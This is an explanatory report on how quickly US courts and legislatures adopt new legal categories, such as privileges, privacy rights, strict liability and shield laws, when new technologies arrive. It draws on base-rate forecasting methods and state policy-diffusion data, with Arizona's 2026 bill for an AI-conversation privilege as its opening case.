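# How Often and How Fast Courts and Legislatures Adopt New Legal Categories for New Technologies

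## What counts as a new legal category, and how to count adoptions

A legal category is a kind of right, duty, privilege or status to which the law attaches its own rules. Examples include copyright, the privilege that covers talks between lawyer and client, and the corporation, a status that lets a group of people own property and sue under a single name. New technologies regularly bring demands for new categories. Since the 1890s, campaigners, companies and scholars have asked legislatures and courts for a privilege covering reporters' sources, a special right in software, ownership of personal data and legal personhood for robots. Some of these requests succeeded and others never did. The United States has the richest record of such requests because fifty states decide the same question separately and at different times.

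One such request, still open, is for an American state to give conversations with an AI system an evidentiary privilege, a rule that keeps a communication out of court even when it is relevant. In February 2026 Arizona's House of Representatives voted 53 to 4 for a bill to do this (Arizona State Senate, *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410*, 2026). A Senate committee then held the bill back, and BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists it as dead from mid-June. Meanwhile a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor the related protection for material prepared for litigation covered a defendant's exchanges with a chatbot, according to the law firm Orrick's bulletin *AI Law Center* (2026).

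The lopsided vote raises the estimated probability, and the committee and the judge lower it, but the details don't settle how much weight each deserves. Other bills provide a starting point. Arizona legislators introduced more than 2,100 measures in the 2026 session, and 264 of them, about 12 percent, became law with the governor's signature, according to the Arizona Catholic Conference's *2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026). A forecaster who knew only that someone had introduced a bill in Arizona that year should have started near that rate and adjusted as the details warranted.

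### Which official acts bind

A legal category is recognized when a statute in force or a binding court ruling adopts it. Many official documents do not meet this standard.

A statute is a law that a legislature has enacted. In every state but Nebraska, two chambers must pass the same text, and the governor can veto it. A bill has no force until it clears all of these steps. Arizona's governor vetoed 151 bills in 2026, so passage by both chambers does not guarantee enactment. A resolution usually states the opinion of the body that votes for it and binds nobody outside that body. The European Parliament can use one to ask the European Commission for a law, and the Commission may decline. Uniform acts are model statutes written for all the states to adopt. They usually come from the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, and bind nobody until a legislature enacts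 them.

The force of a court ruling depends on the court. A trial judge decides the case at hand, and other judges may follow the reasoning or ignore it. An appeals court's rulings bind the lower courts in its territory, and a state's supreme court is the final authority on that state's law. *Heppner* is a trial court's decision, so it counts as one judge's refusal. Courts can rule on a question only when someone litigates it, so the timing of their rulings is erratic. Legislatures can usually overturn a judge-made rule unless it rests on a constitution.

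Whether a new category applies can also depend on the division between state and federal law. A valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Patents and copyright are federal subjects, so disputes over rights in software end up before Congress. Privileges are largely a matter of state law. A state's privilege applies in that state's courts and in federal civil suits decided under state law, but not in federal prosecutions. *Heppner* was a federal prosecution, so no Arizona statute could have changed its result.

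Presidents can pressure states over their AI laws. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge those laws. In February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah legislators to oppose an AI transparency bill. An executive order cannot override a state statute, since only Congress or a court can do that, but it can make legislators hesitate, and forecasters have to allow for that.

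### Four outcomes and four dates

Lawmakers who receive a proposal for a new category can do one of four things with it.

Courts and legislatures can create a new category, as Congress did in 1984 when it gave computer chip layouts their own (*sui generis*) right, separate from patent and copyright. They can extend an existing category to the new technology, as Congress did when it put computer programs under copyright. They can refuse, by a vote, by a ruling or by letting the proposal lapse. Or they can bar the category in advance, as Idaho did in 2022 when it enacted a law that an AI system cannot be a legal person. A bar is much harder to undo than a refusal, because supporters must first persuade the legislature to repeal the statute, whereas after a refusal they can propose the same text again the next year.

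It can be hard to tell whether a rule creates a legal category or extends an existing one. This report goes by the wording: a rule extends a category if it applies the existing rules to a new technology, and creates one if it gives the technology rules of its own. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) is an extension by this test, because it would make a conversation with an AI privileged only if the same conversation with a human professional would have been. A privilege for anything a user confides to a chatbot would be a new category. One could object that the privileges the bill borrows, those for lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioral health professionals, depend on the listener being a professional. Robbins, a law professor at American University who thinks an AI privilege premature, points out that they rest on fiduciary duties, safeguards for confidentiality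 and accountability. Without these, the bill's privilege is perhaps a new category under an old name. But wording is the more workable test, since two people can read the same statute and agree on it.

An extension counts as a success if the question is whether chats will ever be safe from a subpoena, but not if the question is whether lawmakers will accept AI as a new kind of confidant.

Speed needs dates, and four of them cover most cases:

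- the first formal proposal, which is the first bill, court claim or official report that asks for the category;
- the first recognition anywhere;
- adoption by half the states, that is, by twenty-five;
- national adoption, by an act of Congress or a ruling of the Supreme Court, or by the equivalent body in another country or in the European Union.

Law professors often propose an idea years before any legislator takes it up, so measuring from the first article gives a longer adoption time than measuring from the first bill. Not every proposal has all four dates. Congress may act before any state does, and the date when half the states have adopted a category doesn't apply to a federal subject such as copyright.

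### Starting from past cases

An event's base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which it happened. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued for starting a forecast there. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they separated singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. People rely heavily on singular information. The studies they describe in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4* support one explanation, that people rank outcomes by how well each fits their impression of the case, with little regard for how common the outcome is.

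The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting and applied it to the costs of transport projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how a forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Kahneman called this the outside view, in contrast to the inside view that a planner gets from studying the plan itself.

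Flyvbjerg retells a story of Kahneman's that shows the difference between them. A team in Israel was writing a high school curriculum, and its members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 more months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how similar teams had done from the same stage. About 40 percent had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this when he made his own optimistic guess but had not used it. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools made little use of the curriculum.

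*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 studies and finds that the evidence favors the method on balance, with exceptions. The method improved cost forecasts in a database of 420 Turkish public buildings, but not in a long case study of a Danish public megaproject. The researcher there blamed the politics of estimating, which no statistical correction removes. One of the reviews the paper covers found no experimental, statistically validated test of the method outside engineering, which is a real gap for anyone who wants to forecast law. The sources of bias do carry over. Flyvbjerg attributes bad forecasts partly to honest optimism and partly to promoters who skew the numbers to win approval, and a bill's sponsors have reason to do both. Counting past outcomes at least avoids relying on the sponsors' own claims.

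The main weakness of the method is the choice of class. Every case belongs to many classes, and these have different rates. The Arizona bill was one of some 2,100 measures from a single session, but it had also passed one chamber, and such bills are enacted at a much higher rate. It was also a bill about AI, a proposal to widen a privilege, and a request for a legal rule to suit a new technology. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, divides it into two puzzles. He argues that the first, what the single true probability is, disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. The second, which condition to use in practice, remains.

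*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class when they make very many predictions at once, though they cannot settle the right class for an individual case. There are only dozens of legal categories, too few for these tools to help. Cantarelli and colleagues find a trade-off across the literature between a broad class, with many cases that resemble the target poorly, and a narrow class, with close matches but too few to trust. Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies. Fusion power plants are an extreme case because nobody has built one, and one group of researchers recommends estimating their cost from other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Robot personhood should be handled the same way. The most honest approach is probably to set the inclusion rules before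 looking at the outcomes, compute the rate for several defensible classes, and treat the spread between them as part of the uncertainty.

### How the counting changes the answer

Even within one class, counting choices greatly change the adoption rate. Suppose that over several decades, state legislatures received eighty bills proposing ten ideas for new legal categories. Four of the ideas became law in at least one state, through eight enacted bills. Four failed, and two of those are recorded only in old legislative journals. The other two are three years old and still pending.

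| How the counter treats the record | Successes | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bill is a case | 8 | 80 | 10% |
| Each idea is a case; pending ideas count as failures | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Each idea is a case; pending ideas left out | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Same, with the two forgotten failures missing | 4 | 6 | 67% |

The adoption rate depends most on whether one counts bills or ideas. Legislators reintroduce the same text each year and copy it from other states, so one idea can account for dozens of failed bills before it succeeds. JD Supra counted 78 state chatbot bills in early 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) reports that many of that year's proposals would require repeated disclosures during a conversation. Forecasters make mistakes when they confuse the rate per bill, which helps predict whether one bill will pass in one session, with the rate per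 idea, which helps predict whether a rule will ever become law somewhere.

Leaving out failed proposals can only raise the measured adoption rate. Failures are easy to miss because textbooks describe the rights that exist and rarely cover bills that died in committee. If Kahneman's colleague had considered only published curricula, he would have missed the 40 percent who gave up. Cantarelli and colleagues repeat a recommendation from earlier work to assemble a large pool of cases first and then select from it by stated criteria. For legal proposals, that means searching bill records and commission reports. The search will still miss some failures, so a rate based on known proposals is best read as an upper bound.

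Statisticians call a pending case censored because it may still succeed, so its final waiting time is unknown. Counting the two pending ideas as failures understates their chances. Leaving them out makes the class look more successful than it is, because a three-year-old idea then enters the tally only if it has already succeeded or failed unusually fast. The Arizona bill failed, but the idea behind it is censored, because any legislator can introduce the same sentence again in the next session.

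### Two formulas

Small samples call for a correction. If an event happened in k of n past cases, a sensible estimate of its chance in the next case is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula assumes that, before any data come in, every rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Four successes in ten cases then give 5/12, or 42 percent, close to the raw 40 percent. The correction matters most when the raw rate is near 0 or 100 percent. If legislatures have rejected all eight proposals of some type, the raw rate is zero, which is implausibly low, and the formula gives 1/10. The formula works poorly for very short records. With no cases, it gives 50 percent, which is far too high for most novel legal ideas.

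This estimate is silent about time, and for that one needs the adoption hazard, the chance that a state which has not yet adopted a rule adopts it in a given year. Call it h. The chance that the state holds out for one year is 1 − h, and for t years in a row (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times. So the chance of adoption within t years is

1 − (1 − h)^t.

The same arithmetic works for ideas as well as states. It also handles censoring, because h is the number of adoptions divided by the total years of waiting, so an open case adds its years without adding an adoption. Suppose the four successful ideas in the invented record waited 4, 6, 8 and 12 years, the supporters of the four failures persisted for 16 years each, and the two pending ideas have waited three years each. That makes four adoptions in 100 years of waiting, a yearly hazard of 4 percent. A new idea of the same type would then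 have a 34 percent chance of becoming law somewhere within ten years and a 56 percent chance within twenty.

When many states face the same choice, at least one may be likely to adopt a new category soon even if each state is unlikely to. Suppose each state that has not yet adopted has a 0.5 percent chance, or hazard, of doing so each year. A particular state, say Arizona, then has a 2.5 percent chance of adopting within five years. If the fifty states decide independently, the chance that at least one adopts in that time is 71 percent, but it would take about 138 years for half of them to adopt. In practice, legislators copy their neighbors, and the hazard can climb after the first few adoptions. The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, to be replaced by the hazards researchers have measured for real statutes.

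## How statutes and court doctrines spread among American states, 1876 to 2020

For laws that have caught on, economists have found that a state without the law has a 3 to 5 percent chance of adopting it each year. At those rates, the state has an even chance of adopting it within 14 to 23 years. These estimates exclude laws that stalled after a few states, and they don't apply to rules made by courts, since judges must wait for someone to sue.

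### Where the statute data come from

Much of the research on how fast state laws spread relies on the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion (SPID) database, which a team led by the political scientist Frederick Boehmke published in 2020. It lists 728 policies and the year each state adopted each one. The adoption dates run from 1691 to 2017, and each policy has between 1 and 50 adopters, with an average of 24, according to *US State Policy Adoption (SPID)*, the manual page for the data in the NetworkInference software package.

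The average of 24 adopting states does not mean that a new law has about an even chance of reaching any given state, because the policies were not drawn from everything that legislators proposed. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) merges lists that other people had compiled for other purposes. The Uniform Law Commission supplied 187 policies, about a quarter of the total. Another 104 came from a study that mostly covered licensing rules for professions, 79 from a collection that grew out of Jack Walker's 1969 study, and 52 from a center that tracks compacts, which are agreements among states. Smaller sources supplied the rest.

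SPID omits failed bills and how long sponsors campaigned before the first state adopted a law. It records adoption as yes or no and ignores repeals, which are rare. An idea enters only after some state has enacted it, and scholars are more likely to notice and list a law that many states have. Researchers call this pro-innovation bias. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa 2025) mentions an idea of the kind that most studies skip, a compact asking Congress to hand health care over to the states, which only four states had joined when researchers looked. *Policy Diffusion Speed* (2022) reweighted SPID's policies to resemble a hypothetical population of all state innovations, and the main results held, though reweighting cannot add ideas that every state rejected.

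### Measuring the yearly chance of adoption

DellaVigna and Kim took 549 policies from SPID and added 53 that they found by searching 11,316 economics working papers for studies of state laws. Economists had thought each of these 53 important enough to evaluate, so adding them addresses the worry that SPID is full of minor legislation. The combined set of 602 policies covers the 1950s to 2020 and omits Alaska and Hawaii, where the records are patchy.

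For each year after a law's first adoption, the two economists listed the states that had not yet adopted it and noted which ones did so that year. They then used a logit regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event, to relate adoption to the law's general popularity in that decade, to the state's population, income and other traits, and to what similar states had done.

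To measure what similar states had done, the researchers took the nearest third of the other states for each state and tested whether more of them had adopted the law than chance would produce. Suppose 16 states have a law. If 5 of them are among a state's 15 nearest, that is about what chance would produce, and the measure is near 0. If 10 of them are, chance would almost never produce that result, and the measure is near its maximum of 1. The researchers did the same for demographic and economic resemblance and for the Republican share of the presidential vote. For party control, they compared each state with the states under the same party. All these measures use the same scale, so their effects can be compared directly.

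A state without a given law adopted it in a given year with a probability of about 0.03 through the 1980s and about 0.05 from the 1990s on. If that yearly probability h stays constant, the chance that a state adopts within t years is 1 − (1 − h)^t, which reaches one half after about 23 years at the old rate and between 13 and 14 at the new one. State lotteries fit the old rate well. New Hampshire created one in 1964, and Mallinson and Jansa count 27 states with one by 1986 and 44 by 2013. Few states followed New Hampshire before the 1970s, though, so adoption was slower at first than a constant rate implies.

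DellaVigna and Kim also counted how many states had each law ten years after its first adoption. The table groups laws by the years in which they first appeared.

| First adoption | Laws | 1 to 10 states | 11 to 20 states | 21 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1970s | 148 | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| 1980s and 1990s | 167 | 54% | 22% | 25% |
| 2000s and 2010s | 46 | 33% | 37% | 30% |

In the table, adoption speeds up only after 2000, a decade later than in the yearly probabilities from the regression. The regression counts every adoption made in a decade, including adoptions of older laws, while the table groups laws by when they began.

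Most of the gain is in the middle column. The share of laws that reached more than 20 states also rose, but the last group has only 46 laws, so the differences could easily be chance, and DellaVigna and Kim interpret them as no change. The share was 22 percent for all the earlier laws combined and 30 percent for the recent ones, a difference that could still be chance. The early steps of adoption have therefore sped up, but the evidence that laws now reach half the states sooner is weak.

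### Parties

Party politics probably explains the pattern, since a law that only one party likes stops spreading once the states willing to adopt it have done so. Until the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states had it. Distance still matters about as much as it did, but since 2000 party control of state government has mattered more. In the 2010s, for a state where one party held the governorship and both chambers, moving the party measure from 0 to 1 nearly doubled the odds of adoption, raising a 5 percent yearly chance to about 9 percent. States with divided governments did not follow one another in this way.

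Those are correlations, and states under the same party may have voters who want the same things. DellaVigna and Kim checked this by adding survey measures of voters' policy views, and the party effect barely changed. They also followed states in which one party had just gained full control. Since 1990, such a change has added about 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of adopting laws that lean toward the new governing party, relative to laws that lean the other way. It has not raised the chance of adopting laws with no partisan lean. Between 1950 and 1989, a change of control had no partisan effect.

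The economists simulated the spread of a law that California adopts in 2000. Under the adoption patterns of the 1990s, it spreads mainly through the West. Under those of the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

A proposal's party label therefore strongly affects how it spreads, and that label can change. State vaccination rules adopted since 1980 spread regardless of party, but party control strongly predicted adoption of the pandemic measures of 2019 to 2021. A proposed right or privilege that draws votes from both parties today could become partisan once a governor or president campaigns on it.

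It is harder to predict which state goes first. DellaVigna and Kim found that more urban states innovate more, but found no sign that richer or larger states do. California ranks first, Connecticut is near the top, and Texas and Florida are in the middle.

### What the hazard leaves out

The 3 to 5 percent figure covers only laws that at least five states adopted over a span of at least three years, because DellaVigna and Kim dropped the rest. They counted each law from the year of its first adoption to the year of its last. This leaves out the campaign before any state acted, which may be the longest part of the process for a new legal category. It also leaves out the later years in which the remaining states still did not adopt the law, which raises the measured hazard.

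An invented example shows how much the missing laws could matter. Suppose that of ten ideas that at least one state enacts, four reach five states and then spread to 5 percent of the remaining states each year, while the other six stop after one or two states. A given state has a 40 percent chance of adopting each of the four within ten years, but only about a 16 percent chance of adopting an idea picked at random from the ten. Nobody knows what share of ideas stall, which is the number a forecaster most needs when a proposal is new.

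Early adoptions can also mislead researchers about what drives a law's spread. Mallinson and Jansa took 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted and reran a hazard regression for each one as adoptions accumulated, to see what a study done at each point would have found. The estimated influence of neighboring states varied widely until about 20 states had adopted a policy, and its statistical significance kept changing even after that. Only 22 of the 83 policies showed a significant neighbor effect at any stage. Mallinson and a coauthor had reported in 2018 that medical marijuana laws spread along ideological lines, but the pattern disappeared when they added later adoptions. When only three or four states have adopted a category, their location is poor evidence of which states will adopt it next.

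### Why court doctrines spread differently

Canon and Baum (1981), in *Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations*, traced 23 new doctrines of tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, through the state courts from 1876 to 1975. They concluded that doctrines spread very differently from statutes, largely because courts depend on litigants. Legislators can introduce a copy of another state's law on their own initiative, but judges who want to adopt another state's doctrine have to wait until someone with the right kind of injury sues, makes the right argument and appeals.

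One of their results supports this explanation. *Ecology and Culture in the Communication of Precedent among State Supreme Courts* (Harris 1985) reports that Canon and Baum found more innovative courts in more populous states, and that industry and urban life made no consistent difference after accounting for population. Larger populations bring more lawsuits, which give courts more chances to rule. DellaVigna and Kim found no such advantage for the legislatures of large states, which can act without plaintiffs.

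Researchers disagree about whether court doctrines spread by region. Canon and Baum found no regional pattern in the order in which courts adopted doctrines. Lutz, who studied eight tort doctrines, found regional leaders whose neighbors followed them. Harris examined more than 18,000 citations between state supreme courts from 1870 to 1970 and found that judges tend to cite courts in states linked to their own by migration. Citations are weaker evidence than adoptions, since judges may look for supporting cases after they have decided. Lutz also found that the states that led their regions in adopting statutes were mostly not the ones that led in adopting doctrines, so forecasters can infer little about a state's courts from how early its legislature acts.

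Bird and Smythe (2008), in *The Structure of American Legal Institutions and the Diffusion of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, use the example of a fired worker to describe the steps before a court rules on a new kind of claim. The worker has to believe that a claim exists, perhaps after hearing of a case elsewhere, and a lawyer has to think it strong enough to take before a judge considers it. A ruling in another state can help at each step, so it can prompt a lawsuit as well as influence its result.

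A court's yearly hazard of adopting a doctrine is roughly the chance that a suitable case arrives that year multiplied by the chance that the judges accept the doctrine. If a state's highest court gets such a case once a decade and accepts the doctrine half the time, the hazard is 5 percent. If the case comes once in thirty years, the hazard is at most about 3.3 percent, even if the judges are certain to accept. A refusal lowers the hazard further because later judges must overcome the precedent, whereas a rejected bill creates no such obstacle for later legislatures.

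### The right to privacy

In December 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. Cheap handheld cameras had recently come on the market, and newspapers were printing gossip about people without their consent. Existing law offered these people little help, because libel covered only falsehoods, while the gossip was often true, and contract bound only those who had agreed to something. Warren and Brandeis argued that older rulings, such as those that let people block publication of their private letters, already rested on a general right to be let alone, and that judges needed only to recognize it.

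Judges were at first reluctant to recognize a right to privacy. Michigan's supreme court refused to do so in 1899, in a suit over a dead man's portrait on a cigar label. In New York, Abigail Roberson sued after a flour company put her picture on some 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. The state's highest court ruled against her in 1902, four votes to three, and pointed out that the legislature was free to act. In 1903 the legislature passed a statute that forbade the use of a person's name or picture in advertising or trade without written consent.

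In 1905, Georgia's supreme court became the first state high court to recognize the right to privacy. It ruled for Paolo Pavesich, an artist whose photograph had appeared in an insurance advertisement next to a testimonial he never gave. The first statute came 13 years after the 1890 article, and the Georgia ruling came 15 years after it. The New York court's refusal to recognize the right probably hastened the statute by making the gap in the law obvious.

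Wide adoption took much longer. Virginia and Utah passed statutes like New York's within a few years. Kentucky's highest court followed Georgia in 1909, but Rhode Island's refused to recognize the right that same year. In 1939 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, included the right in its *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law that is not binding but is often cited by judges. William Prosser, the leading torts scholar of the time, wrote in 1960 that an overwhelming majority of American courts recognized the right in some form. That suggests that half the states had it by some point in the 1950s, about fifty years after Georgia, for a hazard of only 1.4 percent a year. Minnesota's supreme court did not recognize the right until 1998, in a suit over a private vacation photograph that employees of a store's photo lab had allegedly passed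 around.

The right that spread was also narrower than the one Warren and Brandeis wanted. They had aimed to restrain the press, but the plaintiffs who won early cases were mostly people whose faces had appeared in advertisements, and newspapers that printed true stories generally won. Prosser split the case law into four wrongs: intruding on someone's private life, publicizing private facts, putting a person in a false light, and exploiting a name or likeness for gain. States could adopt some of these and not others, and Minnesota's court declined the false-light claim. The year a state "adopted privacy" can therefore depend on which of the four a researcher counts.

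### Strict product liability

Plaintiffs and legislators now want to apply strict product liability to AI systems. This doctrine makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. In the nineteenth century the rule was nearly the opposite. *The Tort Revolution* (Drake 2010) describes a Missouri farm worker killed in 1888 when a threshing machine broke apart. His widow lost her lawsuit because he had not bought the machine himself and so had no contract with its maker.

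Justice Roger Traynor of California's supreme court proposed strict liability in 1944, in a separate opinion in a case about an exploding soda bottle. His colleagues decided the case on other grounds. The court adopted strict liability 19 years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (January 1963), when it held a toolmaker strictly liable to a man who was struck by a piece of wood while using its power tool.

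Two years after *Greenman*, the American Law Institute published strict liability as section 402A of its second *Restatement of Torts*. According to Drake, the drafters first proposed the section without citing any case, and after the court decided *Greenman* they cited only that one. So the section described the law of one state, but judges elsewhere cited it as authority. Missouri adopted strict liability in 1969, half the states had probably done so by the early 1970s, and most had by the 1980s.

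Half the states adopted strict product liability within about ten years, which implies an annual hazard of adoption near 7 percent, roughly five times the rate for the right to privacy. The American Law Institute's timing may be part of the reason, since it endorsed strict liability two years after the first court did, and the right to privacy 34 years after. But defective products also injure many people and led to a steady supply of lawsuits, so the endorsement cannot explain the whole difference.

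Drake credits the change to professors and judges who had absorbed progressive ideas about law as students, and he stresses that no organized litigation campaign lay behind it. His account is compatible with Canon and Baum's, since judges eager to change the law still needed cases. In North Carolina, for example, the supreme court ruled in 1964 against a woman who had found a fly in her soda, because she had no contract with the bottler. Her lawyers never argued for strict liability and never cited *Greenman*. Justice Susie Sharp urged something very like strict liability in a separate opinion, but the majority had no need to consider it. In 1995 the state's legislature rejected strict liability by statute.

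A researcher could defensibly record Alabama as adopting strict liability in 1965, in 1976 or never. In 1965 its legislature widened sellers' liability for injuries so far that Prosser thought it had effectively enacted strict liability. In 1976 the state's supreme court announced its own doctrine, which made it easier to sue manufacturers but still let them argue that the user had been careless.

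Bird and Smythe (2012), in *Social Network Analysis and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule*, tested which other states' rulings influenced state courts between 1963 and 1987. States in the same federal circuit, the region served by one federal appeals court, were an important reference group for one another. Economic and political conditions mattered less. The circuit's influence is surprising at first because product liability is state law, and state judges need not defer to federal courts on it. Their earlier study of firing cases found the same pattern and suggested that it may arise because federal judges often attend meetings of the state bar associations in their circuits. If so, doctrines spread through professional contact, and whether two states are neighbors is only a rough measure of that contact.

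They also found that state courts were more likely to adopt strict liability when either party controlled both the governorship and the legislature. An earlier version of the paper, *Legal Precedents, Judicial Discretion, and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule*, notes that this contradicts an economic hypothesis that judges should be more cautious under a united government, because it can more easily overturn their rulings by statute. The abstracts do not explain the result.

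### Doctrines that began together and spread apart

Abraham (2009) observes that differences between states' tort rules look stark at any one moment but often shrink over several decades, and gives strict liability as an example. Employment law provides a test of whether states normally converge on a new doctrine, because judges created three related exceptions to the same old rule, that an employer may fire a worker at any time for any reason.

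The public policy exception bars employers from firing someone for reasons such as serving on a jury. The implied contract exception holds employers to promises in their staff handbooks. The good faith exception bars them from firing workers to avoid paying what those workers have earned, such as a pension about to fall due. Bird and Smythe's 2008 study gives dates for all three exceptions, and the table lists those dates beside the cases above.

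| Rule | First state | Half the states | Eventual reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1964 | by 1986 | 44 by 2013 |
| Right to privacy | 1903 by statute, 1905 by court | probably 1950s | nearly all |
| Strict product liability | 1963 | probably early 1970s | most, with a few refusals |
| Public policy exception | 1959 | probably 1980s | 43 |
| Implied contract exception | before 1978 | by 1986 | 41 |
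| Good faith exception | before 1978 | not reached | 11 |

California created the public policy exception in 1959, but few other states adopted it for about twenty years. Then 34 states adopted it between 1979 and 1994. The implied contract exception spread faster. Michigan's supreme court accepted it in a highly publicized case in 1980, California followed in 1981, and by 1986 courts in 25 other states had done the same. A hazard rate averaged over the whole period would have badly underestimated adoption in the 1980s and overestimated it in the 1960s.

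State courts considered the good faith exception in the same decades as the other two, but only 11 states adopted it. A list of doctrines that transformed American law would probably omit it, and Canon and Baum's 23 tort doctrines may also be weighted toward ideas that lawyers had already noticed. California's courts had adopted all three exceptions by the early 1980s, so a forecaster who knew only that would have had no reason to expect 43 states to adopt one and 11 to adopt another.

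## Confidentiality privileges for reporters, therapists and telegraph users, 1876 to 2026

Courts and legislatures can both create evidentiary privileges, so the history of privileges shows how each responds to the same kind of request. Telegraph users were among the first to seek a privilege because of a new technology. After the disputed presidential election of 1876, congressional committees ordered Western Union, which carried most American telegrams and kept copies, to hand over messages that politicians had sent during the contest. When the company resisted, the House of Representatives held the manager of Western Union's New Orleans office in contempt. Early in 1877 the company handed over about 30,000 telegrams. Some leaked to the *New York Tribune*, which in 1878 decoded and printed messages in which Democratic agents had discussed buying electoral votes.

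In 1878 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ex parte Jackson* that officials needed a warrant to open a sealed letter in the mail. Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge and a leading writer on the Constitution, argued in an article the next year that telegrams deserved the same protection because people who sent them were only using a faster form of mail.

Most judges rejected a privilege for telegrams. Maine's highest court held in 1870 that a telegraph company's employees had to testify about messages like any other witnesses. In 1880 Missouri's supreme court freed a Western Union manager who had defied a grand jury, but only because the jury had demanded telegrams in bulk without saying which ones it needed. Many states made it a crime for telegraph employees to reveal messages, but courts did not accept these laws as a defense against a subpoena.

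Congress never enacted a telegraph privilege. The Communications Act of 1934 forbade carriers to disclose wire and radio messages but made an exception for court subpoenas, which were Cooley's concern. The argument about sealed letters came up again a century after Cooley, over Internet search records.

### Why judges resist new privileges

A privilege keeps out evidence that may be reliable, and is sometimes the best available, whereas most rules that exclude evidence do so because it might mislead a jury. This harms whoever needed the evidence, who may be an injured plaintiff or an innocent defendant. Courts therefore start from the maxim that the public has a right to every man's evidence, and they ask anyone who wants an exception to justify it. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court said that privileges are "not lightly created nor expansively construed".

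The usual justification for these privileges is that some conversations would not happen without a promise of secrecy. If clients would hide the truth from lawyers who might have to repeat it, courts lose little testimony by recognizing a privilege, because without it the lawyers would have nothing to repeat. Whether this holds for a given relationship is a factual question, and the evidence is usually poor.

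### Shield laws, state by state

A shield law lets journalists refuse to reveal their sources and, in many states, their unpublished material. Maryland enacted the first in 1896, some years after a judge jailed a *Baltimore Sun* reporter, John Morris, for refusing to name a source to a grand jury. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American authority on evidence, called the statute detestable and predicted that it would probably remain unique. New Jersey passed the second shield law in 1933, 37 years after Maryland's.

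The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a nonprofit that gives journalists legal help, lists years for most of the later laws in its state-by-state guide, *Shield law statute*. The table combines those years with the enactment dates of the remaining statutes.

| Period | States that enacted a law | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 to 1929 | 1 | 1 |
| 1930s | 7 | 8 |
| 1940s | 4 | 12 |
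| 1950s | 0 | 12 |
| 1960s | 4 | 16 |
| 1970 to June 1972 | 3 | 19 |
| July 1972 to 1979 | 7 | 26 |
| 1980s | 0 | 26 |
| 1990s | 5 | 31 |
| 2000s | 5 | 36 |
| 2010s | 5 (and Hawaii's lapsed) | 40 |
| 2020 to December 2026 | 3 (including Hawaii again) | 43 |

The break in 1972 marks *Branzburg v. Hayes*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let reporters withhold evidence from grand juries. The Court counted 17 state statutes, a figure that the First Amendment Encyclopedia repeats. The table has 19 because it includes Illinois and Rhode Island, which passed theirs in 1971. The later totals agree with Cohen's count of 31 states in *Journalists' Privilege to Withhold Information in Judicial and Other Proceedings* (2005).

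By 1974, half the states had a shield law, 78 years after Maryland passed the first. The average adoption hazard over that period was 0.9 percent a year, lower even than the rate for the right to privacy. But the rate varied widely over time. In 1973 and 1974, seven of the 31 states without a law passed one, a hazard of about 12 percent a year. No state passed one in the next fifteen years. Since 1990 the hazard has been a little over 3 percent a year, close to what DellaVigna and Kim found for ordinary statutes.

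Many of the laws followed a defeat in court. Minnesota, North Dakota and Tennessee all acted in response to *Branzburg*. In Georgia, a state supreme court justice suggested during oral argument that a privilege would have to come from the legislature, which enacted one in 1990. South Carolina passed its law in 1993, after a federal judge confined four reporters who would not testify at a state senator's corruption trial. North Carolina passed its law in 1999, a year after an appeals court refused to protect a television reporter's interview with a murder suspect's lawyer. New York's privacy statute of 1903 also followed a defeat in court. Such a defeat gives campaigners a victim to point to, and legislators can no longer use the excuse that judges will handle the matter.

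Strong protection from the courts also seems to reduce demand for a statute. Iowa has no statute, and the Reporters Committee suggests that strong protection from the state's courts has given news organizations little reason to campaign for one. Wyoming's press association has discussed a law, but no legislator has ever filed a bill.

Sponsors of privilege bills for reporters often had to accept a weaker law. Florida's governor vetoed an absolute privilege for confidential sources in 1993, and a qualified one passed in 1998. A qualified privilege typically gives way if the other side proves that the information is relevant, unavailable elsewhere and essential to the case. In Texas, bills failed in 2005 and 2007 because prosecutors opposed them. In 2009 a committee chairman pushed the two sides into four negotiating sessions, the last more than thirteen hours long, and a bill then passed both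 chambers unanimously. According to Johnson's *The Press, National Security, and Civil Discourse* (2020), only fourteen states and the District of Columbia give reporters an absolute or nearly absolute privilege.

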